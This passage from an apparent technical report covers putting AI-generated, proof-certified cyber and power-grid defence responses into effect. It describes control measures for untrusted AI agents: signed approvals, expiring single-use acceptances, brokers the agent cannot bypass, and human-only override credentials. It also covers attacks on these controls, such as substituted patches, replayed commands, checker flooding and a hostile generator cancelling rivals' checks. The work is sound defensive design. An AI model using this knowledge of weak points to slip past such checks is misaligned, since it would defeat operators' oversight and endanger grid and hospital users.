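ARIA attributed the change to the rapid progress of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to a failure of physical models. Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme still lists grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible demonstrations, but without the second round it is less likely to show before it ends whether certificates can support decisions about a real power grid.

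Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. For a load cut, that means someone has to keep the value of *H* up to date.

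## Putting an accepted response into effect

Even if the model is accurate, an acceptance can go out of date within seconds. The checker establishes that one exact response obeys one version of the policy in the state the proof assumes. Before the response takes effect, somebody may alter it, the policy may change, or another response may use up capacity the proof relied on.

### What an acceptance must specify

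Besides an identifier for the policy, Gabbay's certificates record the action itself, the version of the compiler that translated the policy and the settings of the proof system. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a program, the broker, that carries out an AI agent's changes to cloud systems. The agent has no permission to make them directly. The broker acts only on signed approvals, which also record the state of the system, a period of validity and a number that works only once. These approvals aren't proofs, but the acceptance of a proof needs the same details:

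| The acceptance specifies | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| A digest of the response (a short code computed from its exact bytes) | An attacker substitutes a different patch after the check |
| The policy version | The defender has since protected a hospital, but an older acceptance still allows cutting it off |
| The assumed state | A response closes one network link after the other has failed |
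| An expiry time | Somebody deploys last week's emergency filter |
| A single-use number | Somebody repeats a command to cut 60 MW of load, and customers lose 120 MW |

The program that carries out the response has to apply these details correctly. *ZeroGate* (2026) points out that a digest does not help if the program computes it from one version and sends another. If two regions keep separate lists of used numbers, both can accept a copy of the same approval.

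### When the state changes after the check

Suppose a power line has 100 MW of spare capacity, and a response would move 60 MW onto it. The checker accepts the proof, but before the move, customers on that line start drawing another 50 MW. The response then overloads the line by 10 MW even though the proof is still valid, because the proof assumes 100 MW of spare capacity and only 50 MW was left.

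The simplest remedy is to recheck the live state just before acting. In He and Yu's example, an AI agent gets approval to open a firewall port for part of a network, and somebody then shuts that part down. The broker detects the change and refuses. At its strictest setting, it refuses after any change in the recorded state, even to a text label, and it rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. A certificate can avoid most needless refusals by listing only the facts its proof uses. For the power line, the only fact needed is "at least 60 MW is spare", which one comparison can confirm.

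A short gap remains between the comparison and the change. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking the response, the policy and the approval in one indivisible step immediately before the change. If a condition must still hold when the change takes effect, *ZeroGate* suggests a lease, which reserves the resource for a limited time, or a check by the receiving system. Neither stops customers from switching on appliances, so a power grid also needs a margin for added demand.

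Ciliberto and colleagues include the margin in the proof. Between the agent's actions, their Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, in which it waits, corrects a problem or shuts the task down. The agent must prove that its action is safe in every state the system could reach within a stated number of these steps. The acceptance covers one action and expires after that many steps. In one example, the rules also prevent the agent from spending the money and time needed for a safe shutdown.

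The same approach works for the power line. Suppose the spare capacity falls by at most 2 MW per second, and an automatic control needs 5 seconds to reduce the flow. The line must then have at least 10 MW to spare after the move. If the move takes place *t* seconds after the reading:

100 − 2*t* − 60 ≥ 10, so *t* ≤ 15

The acceptance should therefore expire after 15 seconds.

The defender may also want to cancel an acceptance before it expires. In He and Yu's design, each approval carries the value of a counter at the time it was issued. An operator can cancel all outstanding approvals at once by advancing the counter. In their tests, cancellation took up to 5.2 seconds to reach the broker, which checked the counter every five seconds.

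Checking the resource can't replace checking the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives a case in which an operator reduces a planned move from 60 MW to 40 MW. The line still has room for 60 MW, so the old response passes the resource check even though a newer approval has replaced the one that allowed it.

### When two valid responses conflict

Suppose two responses each move 60 MW to the line with 100 MW spare. Each proof correctly shows that the line has room for that response's 60 MW, but together the responses overload it by 20 MW. As with the closures of the hospital's two network links, each proof rests on the assumption that no other response takes effect. The defender can prevent the conflict in three ways.

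When the checker accepts the first response, the defender reserves 60 MW for it. Only 40 MW is left, so the checker rejects the second response, and the generator can submit a smaller one. *ZeroGate* requires each reservation to belong to one approval, so that no other action can use it. Reservations should also expire, or abandoned responses would gradually use up the line's capacity.

When checking responses in sequence, the defender carries out the first, measures the line again and checks the second against the new state. This needs no record of reservations, but it is slow. If each response takes 6 minutes to deploy, ten take an hour.

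The generator submits both responses with one proof about their total effect. This can allow combinations that separate checks would reject. For example, if two responses each add 60 MW to a line and a third takes 30 MW off, the total is 90 MW, which fits. But the order matters, because the line is temporarily overloaded if the 30 MW comes off last.

Preparing proofs for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten responses have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Reservation is usually the best choice for a single line because it needs only a running total. Checking in sequence is safer for responses that interact in less obvious ways, such as two changes to the same routing tables.

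### Working on a copy: the data-platform design

Some systems let an AI try out a response on a copy first. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, apply this to a data platform named Bauplan. Companies use such platforms to run pipelines, which are chains of programs that turn raw data into finished tables. When a pipeline fails, an AI agent repairs it as follows:

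1. The platform opens a branch, which starts with the same data as the live system but keeps any changes separate.
2. The agent reads the error logs, changes the code and runs the pipeline on the branch.
3. A program written by the data's owner, the verifier, examines the branch and answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the platform merges the branch into the live system in one indivisible step. The owner can later return to any earlier version.

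*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) describes a kind of conflict that the merge prevents. Suppose a pipeline updates table A and then fails before it updates table B. The update to A was sound, but anyone who combines the new A with the old B may get wrong results. With a merge, users see both new tables or neither.

To test the design, Tagliabue and Greco gave agents a pipeline that crashed because two software packages were incompatible. Success varied greatly between AI models, but even failed attempts did not disrupt the platform. They present the test as a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark.

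Despite the title, the agent doesn't supply a formal proof. The verifier tests whether the finished tables meet the owner's business criteria, so its approval applies only to those tables, not to every future input. The branching mechanism can have faults too. Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026) modelled it formally in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* and found subtle counterexamples concerning which branches are visible.

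The most useful part of the design for emergency defence is that it separates drafting from merging. A defender could let several generators work on separate branches at once and merge only a result that passes the verifier's check. If the live data have changed in the meantime, the verifier should check the merged result before anyone uses it. A power grid can't be branched this way, so its operator can only try a response on a simulation.

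### After a rejection or a timeout

If the checker rejects a certificate or runs out of time, the defender has three main choices:

| Choice | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present state | The attack is only suspected or does little harm | The attack gets worse |
| Use a response approved beforehand | The service can run in a reduced form | The response doesn't fit this attack |
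| Pass the decision to people | The harm builds up over hours | Nobody decides in time |

The defender can combine the last two by using the prepared response first, which gives people time to find a better one. The fallback needs its own latest start time. If an attack will arrive in 60 minutes and the fallback takes 6 minutes to deploy, it must start by minute 54, even if the checker is still working on a promising certificate.

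Part of a rejected response may still be usable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a method that drops the claims that can't be certified from an AI's answer and keeps the most valuable set that passes. Similarly, if one of ten filter rules failed the check, a defender could install the other nine, but would first have to check those nine together. If the rejected rule was an exception that let a hospital's traffic through a general block, installing the other nine would cut the hospital off.

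A timeout after the response has been sent is harder to handle, because the defender may not know whether the response took effect. Repeating a load cut could disconnect twice as many customers. He and Yu's broker attaches an identifier to each command so that it can query the target system for the outcome. In 25 simulated crashes during or just after a command, the broker recorded every outcome correctly and repeated no change. If the target system can't report the outcome, the broker treats the approval as used and requires a new one.

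The broker also refuses all changes if it can't reach the service that stores the counter. An attacker who cuts that connection can therefore block every new response. The fallback should work without the broker or the network, for instance through a switch at the site.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, *A* the loss from deploying a harmful response and *R* the loss from refusing a good one. Deploying has an expected loss of *p* · *A*, and refusing has one of (1 − *p*) · *R*. Deploying is better when:

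*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*)

In this invented example, 20% of uncertified responses are harmful, compared with 2% of certified ones, where the policy or the model is wrong.

| | Website | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong acceptance (*A*) | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Loss from a wrong refusal (*R*) | $50,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Deploy if *p* is below | 4.8% | 43% |
| Uncertified: expected loss if deployed | $200,000 | $800,000 |
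| Uncertified: expected loss if refused | $40,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Certified: expected loss if deployed | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Certified: expected loss if refused | $49,000 | $2,940,000 |

The website should deploy only certified responses, but on these figures the hospital should deploy even an uncertified one. A strict rule against uncertified responses would therefore cost the hospital an average of $1.6 million each time.

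But the 20% holds only if the generator's mistakes are accidental. If an attacker controls the generator, nearly every uncertified response may be harmful. The attacker could also create an emergency to make the hospital drop its checks. A better fallback would make the strict rule practical. If a backup copy of the patient records reduced *R* to $300,000, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the hospital should refuse uncertified responses too.

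### Flooding the checker

An attacker who can submit certificates may try to keep the checker busy. At the speed of Lean's official kernel in the Mathlib test, a one-gigabyte certificate takes 5.6 minutes to check, so 11 of them would occupy a single checker for about an hour. Limiting certificate size or checking time helps, but many certificates just below the limit can still cause a long queue.

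The checker should therefore do the fastest tests first. He and Yu's broker takes about 0.08 milliseconds to verify a signature, so one processor core could discard roughly 12,000 unsigned submissions a second. Signature checks don't stop an attacker who controls a generator with a valid key, so each generator needs its own queue and share of checking time. The defender should also keep some capacity free for prepared responses.

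In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, a new request cancels the check in progress. This works when a single agent is replacing its own earlier request. If several generators share a queue, a hostile one could keep cancelling the others' checks.

An outside service may also limit the rate of changes. The broker described by He and Yu handled up to 820 changes a second on Kubernetes, a system for managing server software, but only 240 on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon refused further requests for temporary credentials.

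### When the policy forbids the only effective response

Suppose a policy lets a response disconnect at most 5% of the load, but attackers have removed 12% of the supply. Every permitted cut leaves the grid short of power, and a sound checker has to reject any larger cut.

The defender first has to find out whether the policy rules out every effective response or the generator has failed to find one. The generator could try to prove that no permitted response works, but this needs a different model. The earlier grid model left out power plants that automatically raise their output. Leaving them out is cautious when proving that a cut is large enough, but it could also produce a proof that no permitted cut is enough when one is.

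Keeping the policy fixed during an emergency preserves limits that people set calmly. It also prevents an attacker from getting a protection removed by causing a crisis, and the generator from persuading a tired operator to make an exception. But no one who writes a policy can foresee everything, and a mistaken limit could cause a blackout if operators can't amend it.

He and Yu provide an emergency route outside the normal one. A human operator signs an override under a separate policy, with credentials that the AI agents can't use. The broker raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. They also treat local operators as possible attackers, which suggests requiring more than one signature for a serious exception. One possible arrangement is:

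| Who decides | What they may change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a clause written in advance) | Switch to a higher limit when independent meters confirm an extreme condition | Under a second |
| Operator on duty | Choose from a list of prepared exceptions | A few minutes |
| Two senior staff from different teams | Relax one clause for one response, with an expiry time | 15 to 30 minutes |
| The policy's regular authors | Change the policy permanently | Days |

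Only the option in the first row is fast enough for a falling grid frequency, so the people who write such policies have to decide beforehand how to handle extreme cases. A slower attack leaves time for the second and third options. The generator may propose an amendment and explain its effects, but it should never be able to approve one.

An amendment should relax only the clause that blocks the response, so that the checker still enforces the rest. Each amendment creates a new policy version, which invalidates earlier acceptances, so the defender should recheck the prepared fallbacks at once. Otherwise they may be unavailable when the next response fails.

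Tightening a policy during an attack needs fewer signatures, because a tighter policy can't permit a new kind of harm. But it can block a response the defender needs, so it should expire too.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some harmful responses will pass because the policy has gaps. Koomullil tested a Lean-checked gate on an AI agent's file operations. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the test, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate ones. The log showed which policy clauses needed extending to stop the rest.

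Staged release limits the damage from such gaps, as it would have in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. If a patch fails on one machine in 200, a random test group of 100 machines has a 39% chance of including at least one failure, and a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance.

If an attacker takes over 50 unpatched machines a minute, waiting ten minutes to observe the patch lets the attacker take over 500 more. A certificate can justify a shorter wait, because the defender can concentrate on what it doesn't cover. If the certificate proves memory safety, for example, the defender might mainly watch how many ordinary customers the patch turns away.

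A staged release also creates mixtures of old and new settings, and the proof has to cover these as well as the finished network. Suppose router B sends a database's traffic through router A, and a response reverses this so that A sends it through B. If the defender updates A first, A sends packets to B while B still sends them to A, so the packets loop between the two. Updating B first avoids this.

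The defender should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as an error rate that stays at twice its normal level for two minutes. Switching to the prepared fallback is usually better than restoring the old software, which is still vulnerable.

A rollback needs its own check, because the system may have changed since the response. If an operator moved 60 MW from one line to another an hour ago, the first line may since have taken on other load. Moving the 60 MW back could overload it, even though the line carried that power safely before the attack.
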